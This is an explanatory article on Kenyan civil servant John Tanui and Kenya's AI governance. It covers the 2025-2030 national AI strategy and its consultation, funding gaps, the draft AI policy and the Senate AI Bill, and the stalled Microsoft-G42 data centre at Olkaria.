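# John Tanui and Kenya's national AI strategy

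## Tanui's office and the making of the AI strategy

John Kipchumba Tanui is a Kenyan engineer and civil servant. Since late 2022 he has been Principal Secretary (PS) of the State Department for ICT and the Digital Economy, which is responsible for digital infrastructure and, increasingly, artificial intelligence. A PS is the most senior official in a state department and ranks just below the minister, whose title in Kenya is Cabinet Secretary (CS).

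Tanui's department was responsible for the Government of Kenya's *Kenya Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2025-2030* (2025), which the ministry launched in Nairobi on 27 March 2025. The strategy is a five-year plan to build up AI research, computing capacity and skills. It is not a law, and regulators cannot fine companies for ignoring it.

### What a Principal Secretary can decide

Under Kenya's 2010 Constitution, the President nominates a Principal Secretary (PS) from names the Public Service Commission recommends, and the National Assembly approves or rejects the nominee. The PS administers the department, which in practice covers staff, procurement, committees and the drafts that go up to the minister. A PS is normally also the accounting officer, who prepares the department's spending estimates and answers to the National Assembly for how the department uses its money.

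The Principal Secretary (PS) has real power over whether a plan moves forward, but cannot set policy. The Cabinet Secretary decides what the ministry proposes and, unlike the PS, sits in Cabinet. Parliament passes the laws and approves the budget. The Office of the Data Protection Commissioner enforces the Data Protection Act of 2019 independently of the ministry.

Capital FM's *Govt Unveils AI Committee to Steer National Strategy* (2026) reports that the Cabinet set up a standing committee on AI in June 2026 to lead the strategy and coordinate AI policy across government. On paper, this puts ministers above Tanui in steering the strategy. Much of a principal secretary's remaining work is bringing institutions together. ITWeb Africa's *Kenya advances digital transformation* gives a typical example, a week in which Tanui met the heads of two universities and of the authority that runs Konza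 Technopolis, the state-backed technology city south-east of Nairobi.

### From Huawei to the ministry

Tanui used to run Konza. According to his official biography from the Ministry of ICT and the Digital Economy, he took a degree in electrical and communication engineering at Moi University and later an MBA at the University of Nairobi. He then worked at Huawei, the Chinese telecoms equipment maker, where he became deputy country chief executive and a vice president responsible for Kenya, Tanzania, Somalia and Djibouti. A profile on connected.go.ke adds that he was earlier Huawei's director of technical services in Kenya, responsible for the department's revenue and costs, and its wireless product manager for 13 countries in East and Central Africa. The order of his jobs is fairly clear, but the biography's figures don't quite add up, since it gives him over 15 years at Huawei and over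 seven at Konza but only "over 17" in the industry.

In 2015 Fred Matiang'i, then the cabinet secretary for information, made Tanui chief executive of the Konza authority. According to The Standard's *Matiangi appoints John Kipchumba Tanui as Konza Technopolis CEO*, the authority's board had put forward three names, and Tanui replaced Catherine Adeya-Weya, who had been acting chief executive for two years. He stayed until President William Ruto nominated him as principal secretary in November 2022. At least part of the industry was pleased. In *Congratulations Eng John Tanui on nomination as PS ICT*, a message to the Kenya ICT Action Network's mailing list, Kivuva (2022) recalled that Tanui and his team had made time to show the network's members around Konza.

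Tanui has served under three ministers. The first, Eliud Owalo, was a management consultant whose career had not centred on ICT, according to Techweez's *Who is the new ICT CS Eliud Owalo* (2022). Margaret Ndung'u followed for a few months in the second half of 2024, and William Kabogo took over in January 2025.

Kabogo signed the foreword to the published strategy, but in the acknowledgments two pages later, Tanui thanks "our Cabinet Secretary" and mentions "her support", without giving a name. Tanui or his staff probably wrote the page while Ndung'u was minister, and nobody updated it when the minister changed. The text has other signs of a hurried final edit. For instance, the entry on Kenya's AI skills gap still contains a reviewer's instruction to expand the definition.

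### Who wrote the strategy

The idea of a national AI strategy predates Tanui's appointment. A government taskforce on blockchain and AI reported in 2019, and the National Digital Master Plan 2022–2032 had already called for a strategy when he took office. Almost all the work on it took place during his time in office. Owili and Aoko report in *Kenya unveils Ksh 152B AI development plan* that the work took more than two years, which means it began in early 2023 or a little before.

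According to the Government of Kenya, researchers began by reviewing other countries' strategies and mapping the groups with a stake in Kenya's. Participants at three large workshops discussed the vision and principles and elected a smaller working group from among themselves, which met four times in person and twice online. The researchers also interviewed officials and development agencies, ran focus groups with industry, academics and civil society, held town halls at innovation hubs in the counties, and conducted an online survey. They sorted the results into strengths, limitations, opportunities and challenges, and used these to develop the strategic options. A draft was circulating in early 2025. The drafters also presented the strategy at two validation workshops, one for public bodies and one for the AI community, and reported that participants were "largely in agreement".

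The consultation was broad for a technical document, though uneven. The survey drew answers from 17 of Kenya's 47 counties, mostly from academics, civil society and business, and the published account has no count of respondents. The answers did at least include some unwelcome ones:

- Interviewees complained that donors barely coordinate their support for AI, that big technology companies crowd out small ones, and that many Kenyans who work in AI are stuck in entry-level jobs such as labelling data.
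- Focus groups worried about data sovereignty, meaning Kenya's control over data about its own people, because so much of that data sits in foreign data centres. They also warned against overregulation.
- People at the town halls feared for their jobs, and some asked for a welfare system for workers whom AI displaces. The nearest thing among the strategy's projects is a review of employment law.

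Some survey respondents wanted to let the technology develop before regulating it, while others wanted clear law from the outset. The drafters leaned towards the first view, planning a "soft regulatory framework" for now and an AI Act "as AI matures in Kenya". But at the launch Kabogo promised to send an AI Bill to Parliament within four months, according to Kimani (2025), in *Kenya launches National AI strategy with Ksh.152B implementation budget*.

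The annex to the strategy lists the people who worked on it. Wesley K. Martim, a ministry official, chaired the steering committee, which had seven members from the ministry and one from GIZ, the German government's development agency. Timothy Waema of the University of Nairobi was the lead consultant. The Global Partnership for Sustainable Development Data, an international network that works with governments on data, implemented the project. It supplied three of the seven technical experts and led the interviews, focus groups and town halls.

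The European Union and Germany's development ministry funded the work through GIZ. In his acknowledgments, Tanui also thanks Canada's International Development Research Centre and Britain's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office for their support. GIZ had four people in the 24-member working group, while Tanui's ministry had three, the telecoms company Safaricom two and Microsoft one. Foreign agencies took part throughout as well as providing money, which is a little awkward for a plan in which data sovereignty is a recurring theme. This is not evidence that donors dictated the text, and the Kenyan ministry takes sole responsibility for its contents.

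Tanui himself sat on neither the steering committee nor the working group. Kabogo was the chief guest at the launch. The Ministry of ICT and the Digital Economy's *Kenya’s Artificial Intelligence (AI) Strategy 2025-2030 launched* devotes two short paragraphs to Tanui's remarks. He noted that innovation hubs and other initiatives were already in place to support the strategy, and mentioned a new centre for digital and AI skills, a partnership with the UN Development Programme.

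Tanui can fairly be said to have led the strategy in the sense that he ran the department that owned the project, his officials chaired and staffed the committee, and he was the one senior figure who stayed while three ministers came and went. That continuity probably mattered a good deal. But the evidence does not show that he was the strategy's author, or even its chief designer. In the acknowledgments he calls the work "a collective effort", and he does not appear to have said which parts he shaped. His CV is the only evidence that his time as an executive at Huawei and Konza influenced the plan's emphasis on infrastructure, and participants in the focus groups and town halls also asked for data centres.

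"Responsible for carrying it out" would be a better description, at least until the Cabinet committee arrived.

### How the plan fits together

The vision is for Kenya to become "a regional leader in AI R&D, innovation and commercialization", with benefits that reach the whole of society. Three pillars hold the substance:

- digital infrastructure, which includes networks, data centres and the energy to run them;
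- data, meaning the rules for sharing it and the supply of good datasets for training AI systems;
- research and innovation, with a stress on AI models for local problems and local languages.

Four "enablers" apply across the other three themes: governance, talent development, investment, and a combined theme of ethics, equity and inclusion. Each of the seven themes has one goal. The goals are divided into 27 objectives, and the objectives into more than 80 "flagship" projects.

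In the governance theme, for example, the goal is an agile and adaptable legal framework for AI. One of its four objectives is to develop risk and safety frameworks for building and using AI systems. That objective has three projects: writing local ethical and safety standards, putting them into effect through audits and technical regulations, and creating a national AI risk and safety institute. The intended outcome is better standards for trustworthy AI, and the indicator is the number of ethical and safety standards, policies and regulations that Kenya adopts.

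The last step is the weak one, because the government could score well on that indicator without opening the institute, or open the institute without changing the score. Much of the plan has the same problem. A few projects have firm targets, such as training at least 1,000 potential investors or giving 500 AI start-ups a toolkit of data, cloud credits and software, but most indicators are counts and percentages with no baseline or target. The tables also have no column for the responsible agency or the cost. If a project stalls, readers can't tell from the strategy whether Tanui's department, another ministry or the Treasury is responsible.

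The strategy sets out a rough order of work, starting with policy, infrastructure and training, followed by a national AI policy, research hubs, pilot projects and a system for tracking progress. The ministry reached the policy stage in July 2026, when it opened a draft for public comment.

### The cost and the missing budget line

Kimani reported from the launch that the strategy would cost at least Sh152 billion (about $1.18 billion) by 2030, with half going to digital infrastructure. That is roughly Sh30 billion a year. The published strategy gives no cost figure, so outsiders cannot use it to check how the ministry arrived at the sum or what the sum covers. The large share for infrastructure is easier to understand, because Kenya ranked 101st in the world for infrastructure in the 2023 index of government AI readiness from the consultancy Oxford Insights, which the strategy cites.

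A year after the strategy's launch, *Kenya bets Sh152 billion on AI to become Africa's technology hub* (Njaaga, 2026) described its financing as a problem the government had yet to fully resolve. Njaaga also quoted Michael Michie, a technology executive listed in the strategy's working group. Michie considered computing power, cloud capacity and the use of AI in public services underfunded, and he hoped that a $1 billion Emirati fund for African AI projects might cover some of the shortfall.

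In late November 2026, Kihaki reported in *AI budget gap raises election preparedness fears* that the government had no dedicated budget allocation for AI. Kenya's financial year runs from July to June, so the report came five months into 2026/27 and about twenty months into the strategy. Kihaki was concerned about whether the state could regulate new technologies in time for the 2027 general election.

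A ministry can pay for AI work under other budget headings, such as broadband or data centres, and donors pay for some of it directly, so the lack of a dedicated AI line does not mean there is no spending on AI. Still, the lack of one is hard to reconcile with the strategy's investment goal, which includes an objective to redirect public money towards AI and a project to create a national innovation fund with grants for AI developers. Without domestic money, Kenya will also remain heavily dependent on foreign organisations and private companies for AI funding, which the strategy lists as a weakness that could limit the country's autonomy.

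It is hard to say how much of this is Tanui's doing. His office prepares the department's estimates, but the Treasury can cut them, and the National Assembly has the final vote. No statement by Tanui or reply from the ministry about the missing allocation can be found.

### What reviewers made of it

Few reviews cover the strategy as a whole, and not all of them are independent. *Kenya’s Efforts in AI and Implementation Plan*, by CIPIT, a technology law centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi, calls the flagship projects ambitious. Its praise is informed, since two people from CIPIT worked on the strategy, one as the legal expert and the other in the working group.

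The most pointed criticism comes from Caroline Muchiri's *A Review of Kenya Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2025-2030* (2025), on the website of the University of Cape Town's law faculty. Muchiri praises the strategy's bold vision, its eight guiding principles, its choice of health, education and agriculture as priorities, and the public consultation. She objects to the place it gives indigenous and local communities. In her reading, the drafters treat them as people who generate data, check systems and then passively consume the results, when they also create and look after knowledge that AI systems need. A health chatbot is no use without local languages, and the speakers of those languages have to adapt it before they can use it. She does not accept that this amounts to "co-creation", the term used in the guiding principles.

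Muchiri also argues that the strategy deals with the ownership of knowledge only through intellectual property and leaves out the communal arrangements in customary law. She cites a case where exclusive rights over a compilation of African languages held back further research on those languages.

Focus groups and town halls both asked for indigenous knowledge in AI systems. The drafters recorded this and included cultural preservation among the guiding principles, so they arguably did listen on this subject. But the strategy's own stakeholder map tends to support Muchiri. Under "communities" the drafters listed the Kenya ICT Action Network, the Law Society, the National Assembly and the African Union. They put ordinary citizens under "customers", with high interest and low influence, to be involved "periodically". The ministry does not seem to have published a response to her review.

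Strangely, the same map shows regulators, including the ODPC, as having high influence over the strategy but low interest in it. The drafters listed them as bodies to "keep informed", but put developers, researchers and investors in the group that "must be involved".

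## Rules for AI and personal data

Kenya has no law written specifically for AI, but its Data Protection Act of 2019 applies whenever an AI system handles information about identifiable people. The Office of the Data Protection Commissioner (ODPC) enforces the act. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that a machine makes alone, if the decision has legal or other significant effects on them. In *AI laws and regulation in Kenya*, the law firm CMS identifies this provision as especially relevant.

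In July 2026 the Commissioner's office issued draft guidance on how the Act applies at each stage of an AI system's life, according to Capital FM's *Kenya moves to regulate AI but who will call the shots*. The Act still leaves gaps, mainly where the harm has little to do with personal data, such as when a system is unsafe or nobody is clearly accountable for it.

To fill those gaps, Tanui's ministry is writing a national AI policy, and Senator Karen Nyamu has sponsored an AI Bill. Neither had produced a binding rule by early December 2026.

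### Worldcoin and the law Kenya already has

The Data Protection Act had its hardest test in 2023 with Worldcoin, a cryptocurrency and identity project co-founded by Sam Altman of OpenAI. Worldcoin scanned the irises of hundreds of thousands of Kenyans and gave them tokens worth about Sh7,000 (around $50) each. The company behind it, Tools for Humanity, had registered with the ODPC as a data controller, an organisation that decides how and why to use personal data. Registration does not establish that a project is lawful. In May 2023 the ODPC told the company to stop collecting the scans, but the scanning continued.

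Eliud Owalo, then Cabinet Secretary for ICT, said the company was acting within the Act, but Kithure Kindiki, the Cabinet Secretary for the interior, suspended its operations on 2 August 2023. A parliamentary inquiry recommended keeping the company out of Kenya until there was a law on virtual assets. In June 2024 the police closed their investigation without bringing charges.

The High Court ruled on 5 May 2025 that the company had not properly assessed the risks to people's data, and that consent obtained in exchange for payment was not valid. It ordered the company to delete the data within seven days, under the ODPC's supervision.

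So the Act was strong enough to win the case, but the judgment came 21 months after the suspension. CIPESA, a digital rights organisation working in East and Southern Africa, concludes from the case that regulators should check sensitive systems before anyone deploys them (Kambua, 2026, *CIPESA Urges Kenya to Align and Strengthen Its Draft AI Policy*). That seems right, although an earlier check would have achieved little if the company could ignore the result, as it ignored the order to stop.

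Tanui was already PS during the affair, but no statement by him on Worldcoin can be found. The ministry's answers came from Owalo.

### What Tanui has said about regulation and risk

Tanui's public remarks on AI regulation go back to his first year in office. At a conference on internet governance in June 2023, he asked the industry to propose new policies and regulations. *Tech stakeholders urged to collaborate to tackle challenges* (Kirwa, 2023) reports his complaint that Africa's part in AI was mostly limited to labelling data, while richer countries owned the algorithms and the large datasets and took most of the benefit.

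Tanui's fullest early statement is a keynote for a policy discussion hosted by the Kenya ICT Action Network (KICTANet) on 16 November 2023. Nusu Mwamanzi, the ministry's director of ICT research and policy, read it on his behalf. In the summary in KICTANet's *AI in Kenya*, Tanui acknowledges that Kenya has no policy, strategy or regulatory framework for AI and relies on existing laws such as the Data Protection Act. He offers to develop the missing rules with KICTANet and others. The challenges he lists include barriers to adopting AI, such as a lack of awareness, skills, data and infrastructure, as well as "ethical and legal issues, and social and economic impacts".

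Tanui put more weight on principles in March 2024, when he stood in for Owalo at an international conference in Seoul. TechAfrica News (2024) reports that he called for AI that upholds fundamental freedoms, ethical standards and democratic values.

A year later, he spoke about the misuse of AI at the mobile industry's annual congress in Barcelona. "The absence of clear guidelines has hindered our ability to govern AI effectively," he said, according to Vidija (2025), in *Government to unveil AI draft policy in two months, says PS Tanui*. He wanted global security measures to keep AI in safe hands, mentioned tools that can detect unethical uses, and named cybersecurity and data protection as challenges. Vidija writes that the ministry aimed to balance faster adoption against protection from misuse. Although the headline refers to a draft policy, Tanui appears to have been announcing the strategy,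 which the ministry launched later that month.

By July 2026, when Tanui opened the draft AI policy to public comment, he was treating adoption as settled. "The question is not whether Kenya should embrace AI," he said in remarks that the business site Khusoko published at length, but how to govern it responsibly "while unlocking its full potential". He spoke of protecting rights and building digital trust, but the published remarks name no particular harm. Ogada (2026), in *State tightens rules on AI use of Kenyans’ data*, reports that he also said the draft would address gaps in governance, infrastructure and coordination.

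The strategy lists more specific risks than Tanui does, including cyberattacks, disinformation, surveillance, biased systems, job losses and dependence on data centres abroad. Tanui has clearly named cyberattacks, and his complaint about the low end of the AI value chain is close to the concern about foreign data centres. His "social and economic impacts" might include job losses. In these reports of his remarks, he doesn't mention disinformation, surveillance or bias. He also doesn't mention severe risks from advanced AI, such as a system that its developers can't control or one that helps someone make a biological weapon. His appeal in Barcelona for global security measures is the closest he comes to discussing such risks.

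Other officials have been blunter. *Kenya's AI Policy, As the Government Sees It* (Ngugi, 2026) reports that Raymond Omollo, the PS for internal security, has warned of cyberattacks on government institutions and of AI-driven manipulation of public opinion before the 2027 election. A ministry draft quoted in Business Daily's *Kenya moves to regulate artificial intelligence amid rising use* raises concerns about "data colonialism" by large technology companies and low public trust in AI developers. Judging by his speeches, Tanui sees rules mainly as a way to make adoption work. That is a reasonable position for the head of a department that promotes the digital economy, but it makes an independent regulator more important.

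### The draft AI policy

Kenya's Ministry of Information, Communications, and the Digital Economy began writing the policy in November 2025 and planned to finish by June 2026, according to *Kenya Begins Drafting National AI and Emerging Technologies Policy* (Chepkorir, 2026). It did not open the draft to comment until July, with a deadline of 4 August. A committee drawn from several groups prepared the text. In its *Call for Comments* (2026), the ministry asked people to write to the committee's chair, care of Tanui's office as Principal Secretary.

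No final version of the policy can be found as of early December 2026. Issaias and Khaoma, two lawyers at Bowmans, point out that even a finished policy would not be legally binding. It would guide a later law, which the drafters call an AI governance act.

The draft covers AI and other fast-moving technologies such as robotics and blockchain. Its central idea is that duties should grow with risk. A high-risk system, for example, would need an impact assessment and an independent audit. The policy would not cover personal, non-commercial use of AI tools, or research in controlled settings that never reaches the public.

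A National AI and Other Emerging Technologies Council would set the direction, and an office would handle daily coordination. Techpoint Africa's *Kenya’s draft AI policy is open for public feedback* also describes a steering committee and a public registry of the AI systems that government bodies use.

A proposed Kenya AI Safety Institute would carry out the technical checks. Ogada reports that it would assess high-risk systems for bias, security and compliance with ethical standards before they are widely deployed. Techpoint Africa adds model testing, incident tracking and red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. Safety institutes elsewhere use similar methods to look for severe dangers, but neither report makes clear whether the Kenyan one would. Neither mentions a power to block systems that fail, which would matter more than the list of tests. Kenya already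 belongs to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, and Brookings' *Shaping Africa's inclusive and trustworthy digital future* identifies it as the only African member.

For individuals, the draft has four protections:

- disclosure, so that people know when they are dealing with an AI system;
- explanation of a particular decision;
- human review of important decisions;
- redress when the result is wrong or unfair.

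Under the draft, the first can't replace the other three. This is one of the better parts of the draft, because a notice that "this service uses AI" costs a company almost nothing and does little for a person the company has just turned down.

Companies with systems already in use would have two years from the policy's start to complete a risk assessment, or three years for high-risk systems. New systems would have to comply once the supporting regulations took effect. Older systems may need the extra time because they may be poorly documented and hospitals or banks may depend on them, but three years is a long time for a system that decides who gets treatment or credit to run without an assessment.

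The draft would cover foreign companies if people in Kenya use their systems or if the systems' outputs affect people there. Issaias and Khaoma note that it has no clear test of whether a company meant to serve the Kenyan market, so it could apply to a provider that never sought Kenyan customers. The Cabinet Secretary could accept compliance with an equivalent foreign regime, but the criteria don't yet exist.

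In its August submission, CIPESA questioned the council's independence. It wants the council to have explicit powers to audit systems, demand information, enforce the rules and report directly to Parliament. It also found that the draft commits the government to a new AI act without mentioning that the Senate already had an AI Bill before it.

### The AI Bill

Nyamu is a nominated senator from the President's party, but her AI Bill is not a government bill. Its main proposal is an independent Artificial Intelligence Commissioner who could inspect premises and systems, demand information, investigate complaints and impose fines. According to the Parliament of Kenya's *Bill Digest* (2026), the Public Service Commission would shortlist three candidates, the President would choose one, and Parliament would have to approve the choice. The executive would have more control over removal, because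 the President could dismiss the Commissioner for incompetence or misconduct on the CS's recommendation.

The Commissioner would sort AI systems into four tiers:

| Tier | What it covers | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable risk | Systems that pose severe threats | A ban, apart from exceptions set by regulation |
| High risk | Systems in critical sectors, including health, education, agriculture, finance, security, employment and public administration | Risk and human rights assessments before deployment, records, human oversight, a public register |
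| Limited risk | Systems with moderate risks | General disclosure duties |
| Minimal risk | Systems with negligible risks | General disclosure duties |

The high-risk tier is very broad. On a literal reading, an app that identifies crop disease from a photo and a timetable generator would both need a human rights assessment before launch, because one is used in agriculture and the other in education. The Cabinet Secretary could narrow the categories through regulations, but developers would have to wait to learn whether their products are covered.

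Deploying a banned system, or a high-risk one without the required assessment, would carry a fine of up to Sh5 million (about $39,000), up to two years in prison, or both. The same maximum penalties would apply to harmful deepfakes made without the person's consent and to failing to assess a system's effect on jobs. Breaking the disclosure rules would carry a fine of up to Sh1 million or up to six months in prison. Directors who knew of an offence and did not exercise due diligence would also be guilty.

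Ngugi (2026), in *Senate Committee Rejects AI Bill, Sending It Back to the Drawing Board*, reports that the fines could instead be a percentage of annual turnover. The Senate's digest lists no such fine. The Data Protection Act has one, capped at Sh5 million or 1% of turnover, whichever is lower, so the bill and the Act may have been confused. The difference matters because a flat Sh5 million fine is trivial for a multinational but could put a small start-up out of business.

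In *The Artificial Intelligence Bill 2027*, a University of Nairobi briefing, Latif (2026) asks whether Nyamu has understood the harm AI can do to individuals but overlooked its effects on the country as a whole. The contrast with the ministry's draft is fair, since the draft gives national control over data and infrastructure its own pillar, whereas Nyamu concentrates on assessments, complaints and offences.

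### How the rules would treat a refused loan

Suppose a trader applies for a loan through a phone app, and an AI system turns her down within seconds.

Under Kenya's Data Protection Act, a lender that makes a decision about a trader solely by automated means must tell her so in writing. She can then ask the lender to reconsider or to make a new decision with a person involved, and if it ignores her, she can complain to the Office of the Data Protection Commissioner (ODPC). The protection is weak because it covers only decisions made "solely" by automated means. If an employee approves the system's recommendations with a click, the lender can argue that a human made the decision, and the trader has no easy way to show otherwise.

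Under the draft AI policy, her protections would start earlier. The lender would tell her that an AI system was assessing her application, and the AI Safety Institute would probably have tested the system for bias, since the ministry wants stricter controls on decisions such as loan approvals. After the refusal, she could ask for an explanation, a human review and redress. A later law would also divide liability between the lender and the company that built the model. But she could not enforce any of this until that law existed, and if the app was already running, the lender might have three years to assess it.

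Under the AI Bill, finance is a high-risk sector, so the lender would have to assess the system's risks and its effect on human rights before using it. It would also have to disclose how much of the process it had automated and what it had done about bias, and provide for human intervention. The trader could complain to the AI Commissioner, who could inspect the system. The lender would face the heaviest penalties for failing to do the assessment. The more relevant offence for a biased refusal is breaking the Commissioner's ethical guidelines in a way that causes discrimination, which carries a fine of up to Sh1 million.

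For someone refused by a lender, the Bill would provide the strongest regulator, and the ministry's draft would provide the clearest right to know the reason. There is no obvious reason one law couldn't do both.

### The case for waiting and the case for a law now

The Senate published the AI Bill on 19 February 2026. Mzalendo's *Senate Hansard* (2026) records that senators considered a motion in late March asking the ministry to develop an AI policy. The ministry had already started on one four months earlier. The Bill had its first reading on 2 April and went to the Senate's ICT committee, which took public comments until early May.

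By mid-October the Senate committee had rejected the AI Bill. According to Ngugi, the members thought that heavy fines, criminal liability and constant compliance work would drive local developers out of a young market. On 4 December, Whitehead (2026) reported in *Kenyan Senate Committee Recommends Shelving AI Bill in Favour of National Policy* that the committee had recommended that the Senate not proceed with the Bill and that AI legislation wait for a national policy. No Senate vote on the recommendation can be found, so the Bill has stalled but is still formally pending.

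No record can be found of Tanui or the ministry giving evidence to the committee either. The outcome suits the ministry, which wants to write its own AI act, but that doesn't show that the ministry asked for the delay.

The best argument for waiting is that companies could face two AI authorities, as well as the ODPC and their own sector's regulator, if the Senate passed the Bill and the ministry then set up its council and safety institute. Daniel Omwoyo, an IT expert quoted by Capital FM, said businesses want to know which systems count as high-risk and how a new body would work with the existing ones. KICTANet also opposed rushing the Bill through in its current form and questioned whether the drafters had consulted enough people. Its view deserves attention, though it was helping the ministry with the rival policy.

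Kenya's AI Bill includes regulatory sandboxes, in which companies can test products under supervision, and gives priority to products that meet national needs. A critic quoted in The Standard's *Kenya's AI Bill explained* therefore went too far in saying that the Bill "does nothing to help us innovate".

Nyamu argues for acting now because Kenyans "can't be consumers of AI without regulating it". She points to job losses and to the use of people's faces and voices without their control. In 2025, Korir Sing'oei, the principal secretary for foreign affairs, shared a deepfake CNN video. The Bill would make harmful deepfakes an offence, which would clearly be useful around the election due in August 2027. Whitehead (2026), in *Kenya Committee Proposes National Framework to Counter AI-Enabled Cyber Threats and Deepfakes*, reports that a government committee has also proposed a separate framework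 against such threats. That proposal is not yet law.

The committee was probably right about this Bill. Prison terms for a missed workforce assessment are hard to defend, and the high-risk tier needs narrowing. But its case for waiting depends on the ministry delivering, and the ministry's record is poor. The government AI bill that Kabogo promised at the strategy's launch was due by July 2025, and none can be found. According to Citizen Digital's *Senate Bill seeks establishment of AI Commissioner office*, he had expected it to provide a framework for funding as well as regulation. The policy that is now supposed to come first has missed its target by five months.

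Senators could instead have amended the Bill to keep the deepfake offence, limit the assessments to a short list of high-risk uses, and postpone the institutions until the policy was ready. Little time remains for either option, because unfinished bills lapse when Parliament's term ends with the 2027 election.

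## Data centres, electricity and the Microsoft–G42 project

Compute, meaning the chips and data centres that train and run AI systems, is scarce in Kenya. In his 2026 slides, *Kenya's perspective on AI, digital transformation and its role in driving development*, Tanui put the country's data centre capacity at under 20 megawatts (MW). Operators measure capacity by the electrical power a data centre can draw, which is a rough guide to how much computing it can do. Africa has 0.6% of the world's capacity, according to Africa Confidential's *Data centre boom hits power shortages* (2026).

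The biggest attempt to change this in Kenya, a $1 billion project by Microsoft and the Abu Dhabi AI company G42, has stalled.

### Why the drafters wanted compute at home

Kenya's national AI strategy puts most weight on data sovereignty. It warns that relying on foreign data centres exposes the country to privacy breaches, outside manipulation and threats to national security. It also raises concerns about cost, because a few companies in rich countries dominate the supply of AI chips, and shortages, high prices or export controls could hold back Kenyan developers. Finally, it calls for researchers to be able to train AI models in Kenya, where weak computing power and broadband now hinder this work.

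The sovereignty argument is good for data such as health and tax records. The cost argument is weaker, since anyone building a data centre in Kenya has to import the same chips and then find the power to run them. For training, the strategy favours small models for local problems, including ones that run on phones and other devices. These models need far less computing power than the huge site Microsoft and G42 planned would provide.

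### Targets for data centres, power and chips

The strategy's target is three AI-capable data centres within five years, built to TIA-942, an industry standard that covers a data centre's building, power and cooling. This looks achievable if private data centres count, though much depends on how strictly the ministry defines "AI-capable". Tanui's slides already list more than ten commercial sites, four of them certified to Tier III, which means staff can service equipment without shutting the site down. The state seems less likely to build three itself without a dedicated AI budget.

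The national AI strategy promises to review the power supply to digital infrastructure and raise the share from green sources, but it sets no figure. Geothermal power alone already makes up around 40% of Kenya's energy mix, according to Semafor's *Energy shortfall ‘problem’ scuppers Kenya’s $1B Microsoft data center* (2026), so the government could meet this goal fairly easily and still not have enough electricity.

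Kenya's national AI strategy sets an unrealistic target for making chips. Its table of projects commits Kenya to a national plant making AI chips within five years, although a few pages earlier the strategy says only that Kenya "will explore" making AI hardware. A plant for advanced chips typically costs more than $10 billion, many times the strategy's reported budget, and needs specialised machinery, steady power and a great deal of very pure water. The strategy lists inconsistent electricity and water among Kenya's weaknesses. Its plan for more centres that assemble devices from imported parts is much more plausible, though it would leave Kenya just as dependent on foreign chips.

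### The plan for Olkaria

Olkaria is a geothermal field near Lake Naivasha, roughly 100 km north-west of Nairobi. In March 2024 G42 and EcoCloud, a Kenyan data centre developer, signed a memorandum for a site there. Site Selection reported that it would start at 100 MW and could grow to 1 gigawatt, or 1,000 MW. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 soon afterwards, as World Energy noted, and on 22 May, during President Ruto's state visit to the United States, the two companies announced a wider package for Kenya. The parties had different jobs:

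- G42 would lead the arrangement of an initial $1 billion, according to Ranjan (2024), in *Microsoft and G42 Announce $1 Billion Digital Investment in Kenya*, and would build the data centre with its partners.
- Microsoft would use the site for a new East African region of Azure, its cloud computing service, as Mungadze (2024), in *Kenya gets $1bn digital support from Microsoft, G42*, reported.
- KenGen, the state-controlled electricity generator, would provide the land and the geothermal power.
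- The ICT ministry was the government's partner in the deal and would work with the companies on secure cloud services for the region.

The package also included research on AI models for local languages, an innovation lab with skills training, and investment in internet connections.

The deal was less firm than the headlines suggested. It called for arranging $1 billion, which could include other investors' money, so it was unclear who would pay for the site. According to Techpoint Africa's *Kenya gets $1 billion from Microsoft and UAE's G42* (2024), the parties planned to formalise the package with a letter of intent two days later. Such letters usually leave the main terms to later contracts, and the promised 24 months for opening the site would start only when those "definitive agreements" were signed.

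Officials nevertheless had a target of May 2026. Unnamed officials told Semafor that the ministry drew up a concept note in 2025 to get funding from the Treasury, but the Treasury did not approve it. When Kenyan officials met Microsoft executives in August 2025, the site was clearly going to miss its target. A month later the developers had still not broken ground.

### Two explanations for the stall

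Ruto blames the project's delay on a shortage of electricity. He told Kenyans in Doha in November 2025 that he had learned, after signing the deal, that one data centre needed 1,000 MW when the whole country had 2,300 MW. *Kenya's $1B Microsoft data centre project in limbo over power concerns* (Kimani, 2026) reports that he also described daily power cuts between 5 pm and 10 pm to keep the grid stable. Around the end of April 2026 he repeated the argument in Nairobi, this time putting national capacity at about 3,000 MW, and said that switching on the site would mean shutting off "power for half the country".

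*Microsoft’s African Data Center Falters on Payment Demands* (Bloomberg, May 2026) gave a different account, citing people familiar with the talks. They said Microsoft and G42 had asked the government to commit to paying for a certain amount of capacity every year. The government couldn't offer guarantees at the level Microsoft wanted, and the talks broke down. They also said the companies might eventually scale back the project.

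The Next Web's *Microsoft-G42 Kenya data centre stalls over government offtake demands* explains that Kenyan public bodies would have been the buyers. Under a guarantee like this, the state normally pays for its share whether or not its agencies use it. The developers get steady income they can borrow against, and taxpayers carry much of the risk that the data centre will be underused.

Replying for the government, Tanui told Bloomberg that Kenya was moving ahead with the talks and that the project was "not failed or withdrawn", TechCentral reported. He said the scale of the data centre the companies wanted "still requires some structuring" and that power requirements were still under discussion. "Structuring" could refer to the size of the site, the financing or both, so his reply fits either explanation. It is also consistent with the reports of a stall, since a project can stall without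 anyone withdrawing from it. Philip Thigo, the President's technology envoy, also denied that Kenya had suspended the project, and said Ruto's point was how much energy such projects need.

Both explanations may be true, but the payment dispute probably explains more. It fits the Treasury's refusal to approve the concept note, although Bloomberg and Semafor rely on unnamed sources. Ruto also had a reason to stress electricity, because he was using the project to argue for a $38 billion infrastructure programme. The programme, paid for partly by selling state assets, would raise Kenya's generating capacity to 10,000 MW by 2030. The first phase of the data centre needed only a tenth of the power he cited.

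### 100 MW or 1,000 MW

Tech-ish's *Kenya Stalls $1 Billion Microsoft–G42 Data Centre Plan* has the most useful power figures. Its figure for grid-connected installed capacity comes from the energy regulator's statistics for June 2025, and it reports a record peak demand of 2,444 MW in January 2026. The table compares both sizes of the project with these figures and with the data centre capacity in Tanui's slides.

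| Yardstick | Size | First phase (100 MW) | Full site (1,000 MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installed grid capacity | 3,192 MW | 3% | 31% |
| Record peak demand | 2,444 MW | 4% | 41% |
| Olkaria's geothermal output | about 950 MW | 11% | 105% |
| Existing data centre capacity | under 20 MW | over 5 times | over 50 times |
| Data centre projects announced for 2028 | up to 150 MW | two-thirds | nearly 7 times |

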